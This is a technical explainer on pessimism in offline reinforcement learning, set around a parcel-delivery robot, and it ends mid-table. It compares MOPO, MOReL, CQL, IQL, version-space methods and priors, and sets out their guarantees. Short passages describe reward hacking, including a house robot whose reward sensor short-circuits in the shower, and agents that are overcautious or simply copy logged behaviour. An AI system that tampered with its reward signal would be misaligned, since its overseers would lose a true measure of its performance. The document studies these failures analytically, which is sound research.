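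In an environment small enough to count each state-action pair separately, the penalty is β/√(N + 1), where N is the number of times the pair appears in the data. Optimistic online agents use nearly the same term, with the sign reversed, as an exploration bonus.

To see how the penalties add up, suppose the reward is 1 if a parcel arrives early and 0.9 if it arrives late, and β is 1. The log has plenty of data on the streets but little on the underpass.

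| Route | Reward | Penalties | Pessimistic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underpass: 3 steps, logged 399, 15 and 15 times | 1.0 | 0.05 + 0.25 + 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Streets: 6 steps, each logged 399 times | 0.9 | 6 × 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Long way round: 12 steps, each logged 399 times | 0.9 | 12 × 0.05 | 0.30 |

The algorithm works backward through the underpass, computing 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 for the last step, 0.50 for the middle one and 0.45 for the first. The robot takes the streets instead. But if the long way round were the only alternative, the robot would take the underpass, because the long way's twelve small penalties add up to more than the underpass's two large ones and one small one. If the robot expects to reach a step on only one trip in ten, the algorithm counts only a tenth of that step's penalty.

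A town with many streets has too many states to count one by one, so Jin and colleagues describe each pair of state and action by a list of features, φ. The penalty becomes

Γ = β · √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ)

where Λ is the sum of φφᵀ over the data, plus the identity matrix. The penalty is small if the data contain many actions with similar features, even if they don't contain this one. A robot that has never entered a certain street can be fairly sure of it if the street resembles others it knows. This works only if the dynamics and rewards really are linear in the features.

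The proof requires a β that grows with the number of features and the length of the task, so β is usually much larger than 1. The penalty must also vary between actions to help. Buckman and colleagues note that subtracting the same large constant from every policy's value achieves nothing.

Neural networks make this harder because they don't come with reliable margins of error. Jiang and Xie describe a common workaround, treating the last layer of the network as φ and using the same formula, but the guarantee then no longer holds. Most practical algorithms rely on a rougher measure of how far the agent has strayed from its data.

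### Planning in a pessimistic model

Some algorithms first learn a model that predicts the next state, then train a policy inside the model. This lets the agent evaluate routes that nobody drove. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) argue in *MOPO* that this is useful because the people who collected the data may have acted badly or been doing a different task. But the policy may exploit the model's errors, for instance by driving through a wall that the model failed to predict.

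MOPO discourages this by changing the reward inside the model to

r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

where u estimates the model's error. The formula comes from comparing the policy's return in the model with its return in the real environment. The two differ by γ times the sum, over the steps taken in the model, of how far the model misjudges the value of the next state. If rewards are at most 1 in size, the misjudgement at each step is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the total variation distance between the predicted and true next states, which measures how much probability the model has misplaced. An agent that subtracts at least this much at every step gets a lower bound on its real return.

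The penalties this requires are severe. At γ = 0.99, λ is 99, so misplacing 1 percent of the probability incurs a penalty of 0.99, almost the largest reward available in one step. In practice, u is a heuristic that may not bound the error. MOPO trains several networks to predict the next state and its variance. According to *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024), Yu and colleagues tried only one measure, the largest predicted variance, and later researchers tested others. Predicted variance reflects randomness as well as ignorance, so MOPO can penalise a robot for random events, such as a traffic light changing, even when its model has their probabilities right. Disagreement between the networks is a better measure of ignorance, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes it as the typical choice for methods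 of this kind. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO's penalty for real robots.

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) instead divides pairs of state and action into known and unknown. Any unknown pair leads to an extra absorbing state called HALT, where the agent receives a reward of −κ at every step forever. With κ = 1 and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the total discounted reward from HALT is −100. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that, in practice, the algorithm labels a pair unknown if the predictions of several models differ by more than a threshold.

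Suppose the underpass takes two uncertain steps and gains the robot 0.5. If MOPO's penalty is 0.2 per step, the robot still gains 0.1 and goes through. If the uncertainty is above MOReL's threshold, the robot stays out, however short the underpass is. Yu and colleagues see this as a possible advantage of a soft penalty, since the agent can take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states. But a soft penalty also lets a large enough predicted reward outweigh the penalty, and that prediction may be wrong.

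MOReL can also keep the agent away from state-action pairs where its model is accurate. Kidambi and colleagues define a pair as known only if the agent can guarantee the model's accuracy there, so a pair without that guarantee counts as unknown even if the model predicts it correctly. More data nearby or better features reduce the number of such pairs.

HALT exists only inside the model. If a crowd pushes the real robot into the underpass, the robot won't stop, and it will have learned nothing in training about what to do there. The reward in HALT also matters. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends the simulated trip with a reward of zero instead of a large penalty. Zero is a bad outcome if every other reward is positive, but if each step has a negative reward, ending the trip at zero could score higher than finishing the job.

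*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that the standard versions of MOPO and MOReL assume the reward function is known. Their caution applies only to the dynamics.

### Lowering values or staying with familiar actions

Other algorithms don't use a model. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduced CQL, which adds two terms to the usual training objective for Q. One lowers the estimates for actions the current policy favours, and the other raises the estimates for actions in the data. The terms cancel where the two sets of actions coincide, so the net effect is to lower the value of actions that the policy favours but the data lack.

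*Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the size of the reduction when there is no approximation error. Up to a scale factor, the value of a state falls by

Σ (π(a) − π_β(a))² / π_β(a)

where π is the learned policy, π_β is the behaviour policy and the sum runs over actions. Suppose the operators turned left at a junction 10 percent of the time and went straight on otherwise. A policy that turns left 20 percent of the time gets a reduction of 0.11, and one that turns left 90 percent of the time gets 7.1. The formula uses proportions and not counts, so at a fixed scale the reduction is the same whether the log holds a hundred trips through the junction or a million.

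TD3+BC limits the policy directly. It trains the policy π to maximise

λ · Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

over the logged states, where a is the action the operator took. The first term rewards actions with high estimated value, and the second penalises the distance from what the operator did. This Q contains no penalty for uncertainty, so all the caution lies in the pull towards the log.

Implicit Q-learning, or IQL, avoids estimating the value of unlogged actions. For each state, it fits a value close to that of the best actions in the data, using a squared error that weights underestimates more heavily than overestimates. If the log contains two equally common actions worth 0 and 10, an ordinary squared error gives 5, and one that weights underestimates nine times as heavily gives 9. The algorithm uses these values to update Q, then trains a policy to copy the logged actions, giving more weight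 to the better ones. The resulting policy can combine the good parts of different trips, but it is unlikely to make a turn that no operator made.

Another approach trains several Q networks from different random starting points and uses the lowest of their estimates. If the estimates are normally distributed, the lowest of two is on average 0.56 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of ten is 1.54 below, so adding networks makes the method more cautious. The estimates for familiar actions are close together, so taking the lowest changes little. The method fails if all the networks make the same mistake about an unfamiliar action, because their estimates are then also close together, as if the action were familiar.

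Buckman and colleagues divide pessimistic algorithms into those that estimate their uncertainty, such as MOPO and MOReL, and those that stay close to the behaviour policy, such as CQL. They show that staying close amounts to assuming the largest possible uncertainty about any departure from the logged behaviour, regardless of the data. On an 8-by-8 grid, with datasets of up to 200,000 transitions, the algorithm that estimated its uncertainty approached the best policy as the data grew, while the one that stayed close did not. Poor demonstrations also harm the first group less. Adding thousands of random trips to a few expert ones worsens a policy that copies the log, but an agent that tracks its uncertainty can still predict where the expert trips lead.

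This comparison favours estimating uncertainty wherever an agent can do it well. Buckman and colleagues concede that nobody could yet do so for neural networks, and they describe the use of disagreement between networks in MOPO and MOReL as poorly justified in theory. Keeping the new policy close to the old one also has a weakness. Jiang and Xie note that a common version penalises the logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities of an action. The penalty for making an action a thousand times more likely is then only ln 1000, or about 6.9, so a policy can drift far from the data with little penalty.

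### Every world that fits the log

The penalties in pessimistic value iteration treat each action separately. Version-space pessimism considers whole explanations of the data instead. Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, start from a set of candidate models of the environment. Their algorithm finds the model that makes the data most likely and keeps every other model that fits nearly as well. It then solves

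max over policies of (min over remaining models of the policy's value)

Suppose the robot has tried a gate four times and got through three times. The candidate models put the chance of getting through at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, and 0.7 fits best. If the algorithm keeps every model whose log-likelihood is within 2 of the best, only 0.1 drops out, and the robot plans for the lowest remaining chance, 0.3. After 40 attempts with 30 successes, only 0.7 remains, so the robot becomes less cautious without needing a separate rule.

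Whole models can also express links between unknowns. Suppose the robot knows that the council has locked exactly one of two park gates, but not which one. If it applies a penalty to each gate, it treats both as probably locked, so the park looks impassable. If it uses whole models, one gate is open in each model that fits the facts, so the robot can try the east gate and go to the west one if the east is locked. Its worst case is a short detour. The two ways of taking the worst case in Lavaland differed in the same way.

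Jiang and Xie describe a version that keeps a set of Q functions instead of models. For each policy, it finds the Q functions that are nearly consistent with the data and uses the one that gives the lowest value at the start. Searching over every policy this way is impractical, so a faster algorithm alternates between finding the worst plausible Q function for the current policy and shifting the policy towards actions with high values under that function. Both steps are efficient with linear features. With neural networks, the worst function is hard to find reliably, and practical versions replace the search with ordinary updates that break the guarantee.

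Operations researchers had been solving a closely related problem for years. In a robust Markov decision process, the planner is given a set of possible models, called an uncertainty set, and looks for the policy that performs best under the worst model for that policy. Buckman and colleagues show that subtracting a penalty for uncertainty is equivalent to building such a set from the data's margins of error and solving the robust problem. According to Jiang and Xie, the main difference is that robust planning takes the set as given, whereas an offline learner must construct it and show that the data make it small enough to be useful.

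The maximin rule is the same as in objective pessimism, but the set contains models of the world instead of reward functions. The choice of zero point matters here too. An agent that maximises its worst-case improvement over the behaviour policy departs from that policy only when no remaining model predicts a loss.

### Pessimism as a prior belief

An agent can also act cautiously while maximising an ordinary average if it initially expects unfamiliar actions to go badly. Valdettaro, Li and Faisal (2026) build an algorithm on this idea in *Conservative Value Priors*. Their agent starts with a low estimate of every action's value, updates these estimates by Bayes' rule, and picks the action with the highest posterior mean. They argue that planning for the worst case can be too pessimistic and can badly hurt average performance.

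With a single step and a prior mean of zero, the posterior mean after n trials is

average × n / (n + k)

where k is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the prior. Take the two arms again and set k to 1. Arm 1 stays at 0.70, and arm 2 falls from 0.80 to 0.64, so the agent picks arm 1, just as it would with Hoeffding margins. But arm 2 is now much closer. Seven pulls that averaged 0.80 would bring it level, compared with 143 under the lower bound. If k were 0.25, the agent would pick arm 2 straight away, because its posterior mean would be 0.75.

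Over many steps, the agent never observes an action's full value, only rewards and next states. Valdettaro and colleagues therefore treat each logged reward as evidence about the difference between two values:

reward = Q(s, a) − γ · Q(s′, π(s′)) + noise

A chain of such equations can determine the value of an action at the start of a trip. But if every logged trip stops at the station because the operators' shift ended there, the data don't determine the value of the actions before it, even though those actions appear often. The prior still makes the agent cautious about them, whereas a rule based only on how often each action appears would not.

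Valdettaro and colleagues prove that for any dataset and policy, if the prior mean is low enough and the prior variance large enough, every action whose value the data determine ranks above every action whose value they don't. The proof covers only environments with finitely many states and no randomness. In a small test, an agent learned to drive an underpowered car up a hill from four expert runs. It reached the goal from all 15 starting points, while a standard algorithm without the prior failed. The agent sometimes succeeded in regions where it had no data, although its value estimates there stayed low.

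For larger problems, the method trains a neural network on the usual error plus

α · (Q(s, a) − μ)²

for actions the current policy might take, where μ is the prior mean. CQL pushes such values down, whereas this term pulls them towards μ from either side. The data outweigh it where they are plentiful. To choose μ, Valdettaro and colleagues suggest subtracting the lowest observed reward from all the others and setting μ to zero, or using the value of a simple baseline such as doing nothing. They found no natural default for α and tuned it for each task by running the policies in the real test environments. An offline learner can't do that, and Buckman and colleagues raise the same objection to tuning any pessimism setting by trial.

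A low prior is also an assumption about the world that may be false. The robot is right to expect little from the underpass if the operators avoided it because they had seen the stairs. But if the council built a ramp after the log ended, the robot will keep to the streets until somebody adds a trip through the underpass to its data.

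## One decision on which the two kinds of caution disagree

So far the parcel robot has faced one doubt at a time. Now suppose it must choose among three routes for the same delivery and has reason to doubt both the objective and the data.

Route A follows the streets. The operators drove it hundreds of times, and it is worth 5 whatever the residents want. Route B crosses the park lawn. The operators drove it just as often, and every logged trip has a reward of 8. That figure is right if the residents don't mind tracks in the grass, but the route is worth −20 if they do. Route C goes over a footbridge that no operator ever used. It is worth 9 if the bridge holds, as the robot's model predicts, and −10 if the bridge collapses. Neither figure depends on whether the residents care about the lawn.

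A greedy agent uses the logged rewards and the model's prediction unchanged. Coverage pessimism replaces the prediction for route C with −10, its worst plausible outcome. Objective pessimism replaces the 8 for route B with −20, its value under the less favourable objective.

| Agent | Route A | Route B | Route C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5 | 8 | 9 | C |
| Coverage pessimism only | 5 | 8 | −10 | B |
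| Objective pessimism only | 5 | −20 | 9 | C |
| Both | 5 | −20 | −10 | A |

An agent with only one kind of caution runs into the danger that the other kind guards against. With only coverage pessimism, the robot avoids the bridge but drives across the lawn, because hundreds of trips have left almost no statistical doubt about the 8. With only objective pessimism, it avoids the lawn but drives onto the bridge, as the greedy agent does.

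### What the safe route costs

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the residents mind and a 20 percent chance that the bridge will collapse. The expected values of the two risky routes are then

B: 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−20) = 5.2

C: 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × (−10) = 5.2

The doubly cautious robot is slightly overcautious. It takes route A, which is worth 5 points, or 0.2 less per delivery than route C on average. Route A earns 4 points less than route C with probability 80 percent, an average loss of 3.2, and 15 points more with probability 20 percent, an average gain of 3.0.

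A small rise in the chances would reverse this. A risky route breaks even with a safe one when the chance of the bad outcome equals

gain / (gain + loss)

where the gain is what the risky route adds if all goes well and the loss is what it costs if not, both measured from the safe route. For the lawn, the gain is 3 and the loss is 25, so the break-even chance is 3/28, or about 10.7 percent. For the bridge, it is 4/19, or about 21.1 percent. Route A has the highest expected value only if both chances are above these levels.

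If the residents don't mind and the bridge is sound, the robot loses 4 points by taking route A, which is the most it can regret on that route. Its largest possible regret is 29 on route B and 18 on route C, so minimax regret favours route A too. But an agent with coverage pessimism alone crosses the lawn however likely the residents are to mind, even at a 30 percent chance, when the lawn is worth −0.4 on average.

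*Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (Ganguly and Křetínský, 2026) works through a similar choice with higher stakes. An agent can crawl across a bridge, which lowers its score by 20, or sprint, which lowers it by 1. Reaching the far side adds 100 and falling subtracts 1,000. Sprinting works in benign conditions but ends in a fall in hostile ones. The agent plans for the worst of a range of models, and the range narrows as the agent becomes surer of the conditions. It crawls until it is about 98.3 percent sure that the conditions are benign.

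The break-even formula gives the same threshold. Sprinting gains 19 and risks losing 1,081, so the agent can accept a 1.7 percent chance of hostile conditions. Around that point, the allowance for uncertainty lowers the values of both actions equally, so in this example the agent switches exactly where an expected-value maximiser would. It needs more assurance than the parcel robot needs for the footbridge because the loss from a fall is so much larger than the gain from sprinting.

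### Where the line runs

Coverage pessimism can concern rewards as well as transitions, because offline methods also treat rarely sampled rewards, such as the reward for the underpass, as uncertain. A concern with rewards therefore does not distinguish objective pessimism from coverage pessimism. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) treats rewards and transitions as a single unknown function that the agent learns from its data.

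These methods, however, assume that the log is accurate. Jin and colleagues assume that the true reward function and the true dynamics generated every logged reward and next state. Ni and colleagues consider a model plausible only if it agrees with the data wherever data exist. After hundreds of trips across the lawn, every plausible model gives the crossing a reward of about 8. None gives it −20, so planning for the worst plausible model cannot protect the lawn.

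Under coverage pessimism, the agent assumes that the logged rewards measure the right thing but is cautious because it may have seen too few of them. Under objective pessimism, it is cautious because the rewards may measure the wrong thing, even if it has seen plenty of them.

An algorithm's formula may not show which doubt its designer had in mind. Derman, Men and colleagues (2023) prove in *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* that penalising a policy for certain features of its action probabilities is equivalent to planning for the worst of a set of reward functions. One such penalty measures the distance from a reference policy, which could be the behaviour policy that produced the log. When the transitions are also uncertain, the penalty includes an extra term that depends on the values of the states the agent might reach.

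*Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022) gives the worst-case change for this distance penalty. It lowers the reward of each action by

(1/β) · ln(π(a) / π₀(a))

where π is the new policy, π₀ is the reference policy and a larger β means a weaker penalty. Suppose the operators crossed the lawn on 10 percent of trips and took the streets on the rest. With β = 1 and logged rewards of 8 and 5, the best policy under the penalty crosses the lawn 69 percent of the time. The corresponding worst case lowers the lawn's reward by 1.9 and raises that of the streets by 1.1, which makes the two equal at about 6.1. A designer might have added the penalty because the log was thin or because the reward was suspect. Either way, it guards against an error of about 2 points, whereas the lawn's reward may be wrong by 28.

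### Cases near the line

Suppose builders lay fresh concrete on a pavement. The robot's vision system was not trained on wet concrete and labels it as ordinary pavement. The reward function penalises damage according to the label, so it gives no penalty for damaging the concrete. The classifier in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' experiments mislabelled lava in the same way.

The camera fails because the surface is new, so this looks like thin coverage. If the robot detects that the image is unfamiliar, coverage pessimism will keep it off the concrete. But if the log later gains a hundred crossings of wet concrete, all with the camera's label and the resulting reward, the surface will be familiar and the reward will still be wrong. Coverage concerns what reward the system will return on the concrete, while whether that reward is right is a question about the objective. Unfamiliarity can warn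 the robot about both, but only until the surface becomes familiar. If the robot measures familiarity by the label instead of the image, it gets no warning, because the concrete counts as pavement from the start.

A corrupted reward label can also fall on either side. If a faulty connection changes labels at random, raising some and lowering others equally often, the errors average out and more data will help. If something raises the labels for one action in particular, the average itself is wrong. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, separate the two quantities by writing

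observed reward in state s = Cₛ(true reward in state s)

where Cₛ is a corruption function that can differ from state to state. In one of their examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reward. The function for that state returns 1 whatever the true reward is, so repeated showers give the robot a very precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

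*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses a choice between two actions to show that an agent may be unable to detect such corruption. Suppose the log has 1,000 trials of one action, which succeeded 75 percent of the time, and 9,000 of another, which succeeded half the time. Someone may have changed up to 5 percent of the 10,000 labels. If the labels are genuine, the rarer action is better. But it may have succeeded in only 25 percent of its trials, and someone may have relabeled 500 failures as successes. The data are the same in both cases, so any algorithm that reliably finds the best action in clean data must choose the rarer one. If the labels are false, that choice yields an average of 0.25 less reward per turn than the other action would.

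The suspected amount of corruption therefore has to come from outside the log. Given an upper limit ε on the corrupted fraction, Zhang and colleagues add a term to the usual coverage penalty. In an environment small enough to count each state-action pair, this term is proportional to √(ε/ν), where ν is the pair's share of the data. Collecting more data of the same kind does not change this term. The term is larger for rarely logged actions, because the same number of false labels makes up a larger share of their records. So thin coverage can make a false signal more harmful, though the two problems are distinct.

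The corruption that Zhang and colleagues consider can also affect recorded next states. If a faulty tracker recorded the robot on the wrong side of the river, neither kind of pessimism as defined here would help, because coverage pessimism assumes the record is correct and objective pessimism allows for errors only in the rewards.

An agent also can't protect itself by suspecting every possible corruption. Everitt and colleagues prove this for rewards between 0 and 1 by pairing each true reward function R with its opposite, 1 − R. For each pair, some corruption functions make the observed rewards identical. A policy's true totals under R and 1 − R add up to the number of steps, so a policy that does well under one does badly under the other. Every agent's worst-case regret is therefore at least half the largest possible regret. The house robot might suspect the shower, but it could equally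 suspect the reward it gets for baking cakes. Objective pessimism helps the parcel robot only because somebody narrowed the possibilities to two objectives. If every reward function were plausible, all three routes would have the same worst case.

The clearest case of doubt about the objective is one in which the equipment works and everyone agrees that the robot will leave tracks in the grass for a week, but people disagree about whether this matters. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, study such disputes in small worlds based on trolley problems, where ethical theories judge the same outcomes differently. Each theory has a credence, the degree of belief that it is right. The designer sets the credences, perhaps after surveying the people affected, and the agent's experience doesn't change them.

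One way to choose is to multiply each objective's score by its credence and add up the results, which is how the lawn came out at 5.2. This method requires both objectives to use the same scale. Suppose the objective that protects the lawn is measured in units ten times as large, so that its scores are −2 for the lawn and 0.5 for the streets. Its ranking and the relative sizes of its preferences are unchanged. Yet at a credence of 10 percent, the lawn's average rises to 7.0 and the streets' average falls to 4.55. The break-even credence rises from 10.7 percent to about 55 percent.

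Where no common scale exists, Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that a theory's influence should depend on its credence and not on its units. One of their methods divides each theory's scores by how much they typically vary. In a single choice between the lawn and the streets, the gap between the two options is then the same size under each objective, so the robot follows whichever objective has more than half the credence. It crosses the lawn, because it no longer matters that the possible loss was much larger than the gain. The bridge doesn't raise this problem, since its figures are the same under both objectives.

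Singha (2026) tries to handle both doubts at once in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*. The method gives less weight to a reward when several value networks disagree, which suggests too little data, or when human ratings vary, which suggests an unclear objective. With simulated ratings, it reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6 percent on the benchmarks. But it assumes that the error in the reward is small wherever these measures of disagreement are small, and the lawn could violate that assumption. If every rater looked only at delivery times, the ratings would all be close to 8 and the networks would agree after hundreds of trips. The method would then barely discount the reward, and the robot would drive across the grass.

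### Three forms of overcaution

If roadworks close route A and the robot can stay in the depot for a reward of 0, the doubly cautious robot will stay there, because its worst cases are −20 on the lawn and −10 on the bridge. This loses it 5.2 points on average. Objective pessimism tends towards this overcaution when unfamiliar features are everywhere and the starting state serves as the zero point. Coverage pessimism is less prone to it if the log consists of completed deliveries, because the robot then has at least one well-covered way to complete a delivery.

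Coverage pessimism tends towards copying past behaviour. In the example, it limits the robot to the two routes that the operators used. An algorithm that also penalises departures from how often they used each route will push the robot closer to their habits. Objective pessimism can also lead to copying if the agent measures its reward against a demonstrator or against its own behaviour in training. Copying can prevent the robot from improving on the operators' routes, and it is only as safe as what they did. If they crossed the lawn every day and the residents minded, the robot will carry on doing the damage.

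In the third form, the agent never learns whether the alternative was better. Ni and colleagues illustrate this with two slot-machine arms. The dataset covers only one of them, which pays off half the time. The agent's reward models disagree roughly ten times as much on the unseen arm as on the familiar one. With a large enough penalty for disagreement, the agent chooses the familiar arm on all 100 turns, however often the other pays off. If the unseen arm pays off 90 percent of the time, the agent earns 40 fewer points on average than it would by always choosing that arm.

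Ni and colleagues compare this agent with one that maximises its average return over the plausible models and can adapt to the results it sees during use. The second agent tries the unseen arm briefly, then settles on whichever arm seems better. It does slightly worse than the cautious agent when the unseen arm is bad and much better when it is good. If it spent ten turns on an arm that gives a reward 10 percent of the time, for example, it would lose 4 points on average.

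The same reasoning changes the break-even chance for the bridge. Suppose the robot has n deliveries to make and the bridge is either sound or not. If it holds on the first trip, the robot keeps using it. If it collapses, the robot loses 15 points compared with route A, then takes route A from then on. Trying the bridge is better on average if the chance of collapse is below

4n / (4n + 15)

This limit is 21 percent for one delivery, 73 percent for ten and 96 percent for a hundred. If a collapse also destroys the robot, so that it makes no later deliveries, the limit is 4n/(9n + 10), or 40 percent for ten deliveries and 44 percent for a hundred. At the 20 percent chance in the example, a robot that could survive a collapse would gain an average of 29 points over ten deliveries by trying the bridge, but coverage pessimism rules out that first trip.

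Objective pessimism can also keep the robot ignorant, but trying the lawn would not help. Only the residents can tell the robot whether they mind, so the break-even chance in this case stays at 3/28 for any number of deliveries.

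## What the theorems guarantee, and what they leave open

A robot that never tries the footbridge can't find out how good it is, but with coverage pessimism it will very likely choose a route almost as good as any that its log covers thoroughly. Theorists have proved several versions of this guarantee, but they disagree about how strongly it supports pessimism.

### Why one well-covered option is enough

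The argument is shortest for a bandit. Suppose every arm's true mean lies within its margin of error. The agent picks the arm with the highest lower confidence bound, and we compare its pick with some other arm c, the comparator. Then

true mean of the pick ≥ its lower bound ≥ lower bound of c ≥ true mean of c − 2 × margin of c

The first step holds because the margins are valid, and the second because the agent picked the highest lower bound. The third holds because c's average is at most one margin too low, and the agent subtracts one more margin. The agent therefore does worse than the comparator c by at most twice c's margin, however uncertain the other arms are. In the earlier two-arm example, arm 1 had 10,000 pulls and a margin of 0.014, so a cautious agent does at most 0.028 worse than arm 1.

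A greedy agent has a weaker guarantee. It may pick an arm whose average is one margin too high, so its loss can reach the comparator's margin plus that arm's margin. Nobody knows in advance which arm will look best, so the guarantee has to allow for the largest margin. Arm 2, with four pulls, had the largest at 0.679, and adding the comparator's margin gives a bound of 0.693.

Buckman and colleagues prove a bound that covers both agents and everything between them. Let α be the fraction of the penalty that the agent subtracts, u the uncertainty about the comparator's value, and U the largest uncertainty about any policy. With high probability, the loss against the best policy is at most

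comparator's shortfall from the best policy + (1 + α)u + (1 − α)U

With the margins above and arm 1 as the best arm, the bound is 0.693 at α = 0, 0.36 at α = 0.5 and 0.028 at α = 1. It never rises as α grows, because u cannot exceed U. Buckman and colleagues write that the best α generally lies between the extremes, which can still be true because the bound describes the worst case and the actual loss is often smaller.

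Their experiments include such a case in Freeway, one of four small video games they tried. On moderately random data, a greedy agent came close to the best possible score, while a pessimistic agent barely improved on imitating the logged behaviour. The pessimistic agent was penalised for straying from the behaviour policy, and this kind of penalty is easy to set too high. In their version, it produces pure imitation once α reaches 1 − γ, which is only 0.01 when γ is 0.99.

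### The guarantee for whole routes

For decisions with many steps, the theorems replace the number of pulls with a coverage coefficient, C(π). Each pair of state and action has a ratio, which is the share of the policy's steps that fall there, with later steps discounted, divided by the share of the log's records that come from there. C(π) is the largest of these ratios. If a route spends 20 percent of its steps on the riverside path and 2 percent of the records come from that path, the ratio there is 10. The operators' own policy has a coefficient of 1, and any policy that does something the log never contains has an infinite coefficient.

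Jiang and Xie give the guarantee for version-space pessimism, which evaluates each policy by the worst Q function that still fits the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, its loss against any chosen comparator π is at most a constant times

V_max/(1 − γ) · √(C(π) · log(|F||Π|/δ) / n)

Here n is the number of records, V_max is the largest possible return, |F| is the number of candidate Q functions, and |Π| is the number of candidate policies. The bound for greedy methods has the same form, with C(π) replaced by the largest coefficient of any policy in Π.

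Suppose the log has 100,000 records, the comparator's coefficient is 10 and the largest coefficient is 1,000. Then √(C/n) is 0.01 for the pessimistic method and 0.1 for the greedy one, which would need 100 times as much data for the same guarantee. The largest coefficient can also be much larger. If a town has 20 successive junctions with two turns at each, and routes never rejoin after they split, there are 2²⁰ routes, or just over a million. Any log the owner collects will cover some of them so thinly that the largest coefficient is at least 2²⁰.

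The coefficient counts visits to places rather than whole trips, which helps when routes meet. Suppose the robot passes the same junction 20 times on each trip, and the operators turned left half the time. A policy that always turns left has a coefficient of 2. Importance sampling, an older method, reweights whole trips, and the operators turned left all 20 times in only about one logged trip in a million.

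The comparator doesn't have to be the best policy. If the log lacks the best route but covers the second-best route well, the robot is guaranteed to do nearly as well as it would by taking the second-best route.

The formula is of little use as a certificate for a particular robot. With rewards of up to 1 and γ = 0.99, the factor V_max/(1 − γ) is 10,000. If the coefficient is 10 and the logarithm is 20, the robot's log would need about 20 billion records to bring the bound down to 1 point out of a possible 100, even ignoring the constant. The theorem is more informative about what the loss depends on, which does not include how well the log covers bad routes.

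It also relies on assumptions about F, the set of candidate Q functions:

- F contains the true Q function of every policy in Π. Without this, the worst remaining candidate might not be a valid lower bound.
- For the comparator, F is Bellman complete. If we take any function in F and apply one step of the recursion for Q, the result is also in F. This keeps the comparator's lower bound from being much too low.

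The greedy bound needs completeness for every policy. Jiang and Xie note that enlarging F, the usual remedy in machine learning when a model seems too simple, may not help here. Each new function's update must also be in F, so adding functions can break completeness.

### Knowing the value without knowing what to do

Many practical algorithms, including CQL, try to estimate only the Q function of the best policy. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q∗-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) proves that it is not enough for F to contain that function and satisfy completeness, even with good coverage of the best policy.

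In a version of their counterexample set in the robot's town, the robot leaves the depot by one of two gates, drives down one of a huge number of streets, and ends up in yard A or yard B. One gate leads only to streets that end in yard A, the other only to streets that end in yard B, and the robot doesn't know which gate is which. In yard B, the action that the operators always took is worth 1. In yard A, one of two other actions is worth 1, but the operators never tried either. The best possible reward is therefore 1 in both yards, so the optimal Q function has the same value for every street. The robot can know all these values and still not know which gate leads to yard B, where it knows what to do.

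The robot can find out in two ways. It can detect that the gate to yard B gives a small reward slightly more often, with probability 0.5 + Δ instead of 0.5, which takes on the order of 1/Δ² records. Or it can trace a street from a gate to a yard, but the log holds separate steps, so the same street has to appear both in a record of leaving a gate and in a record of reaching a yard. With 100 million streets, such a match becomes likely only after about 10,000 records of each kind. Detecting a Δ of 0.01 also takes about 10,000 records. The best policy's coverage coefficient never exceeds 2, but the amount of data required has no upper limit, because the number of streets can be arbitrarily large and Δ arbitrarily small. In a longer version of the example, logging whole trips doesn't solve the problem.

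This doesn't contradict the theorem in Jiang and Xie, which requires F to contain the Q function of every policy. One policy repeats the operators' action in both yards. Its value is lower on streets that lead to yard A, so F would have to distinguish the two groups of streets.

Liu and colleagues divide the loss into an estimation error, which measures how poorly the agent knows the optimal Q function, and a decision complexity, which measures how hard it is to choose a good policy given what remains uncertain. Several conditions limit the decision complexity, such as the best action in each state beating the others by a clear margin, or the objective including a suitable penalty for departing from a reference policy. For this penalised objective, they reduce the number of records needed for an error of ε from the order of 1/ε⁴ to 1/ε². At ε = 0.01, the number falls from 100 million to 10,000,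 before constants. They also give the first analysis of CQL, a widely used algorithm, for problems with too many states to list, but the guarantee holds only under extra conditions of this kind.

### Three sources of loss

Jin and colleagues divide the loss differently, according to where the estimation errors occur. For each state and action, let the error be

ι(s, a) = (true average of the reward plus the estimated next value) − estimated Q(s, a)

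It is positive when the estimate is too low. The loss against the best policy is then exactly the sum of three terms:

- Spurious correlation is minus the total error along the route that the learned policy takes. It is large when the agent has chosen a route because of an overestimate.
- Intrinsic uncertainty is the total error along the best policy's route.
- Optimisation error is the amount by which the agent's own estimates favour the best policy's actions over the ones it chose. It is zero or negative if the agent always takes the action with the highest estimate.

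The two-arm example shows how the terms add up. Suppose the true means are 0.70 for arm 1 and 0.20 for arm 2, while the averages in the data are 0.70 and 0.80. The greedy agent uses the averages as its estimates and picks arm 2. The pessimistic agent uses the lower bounds, 0.686 and 0.121, and picks arm 1.

| | Greedy agent | Pessimistic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | 0.60 | −0.014 |
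| Intrinsic uncertainty | 0 | 0.014 |
| Optimisation error | −0.10 | 0 |
| Loss | 0.50 | 0 |

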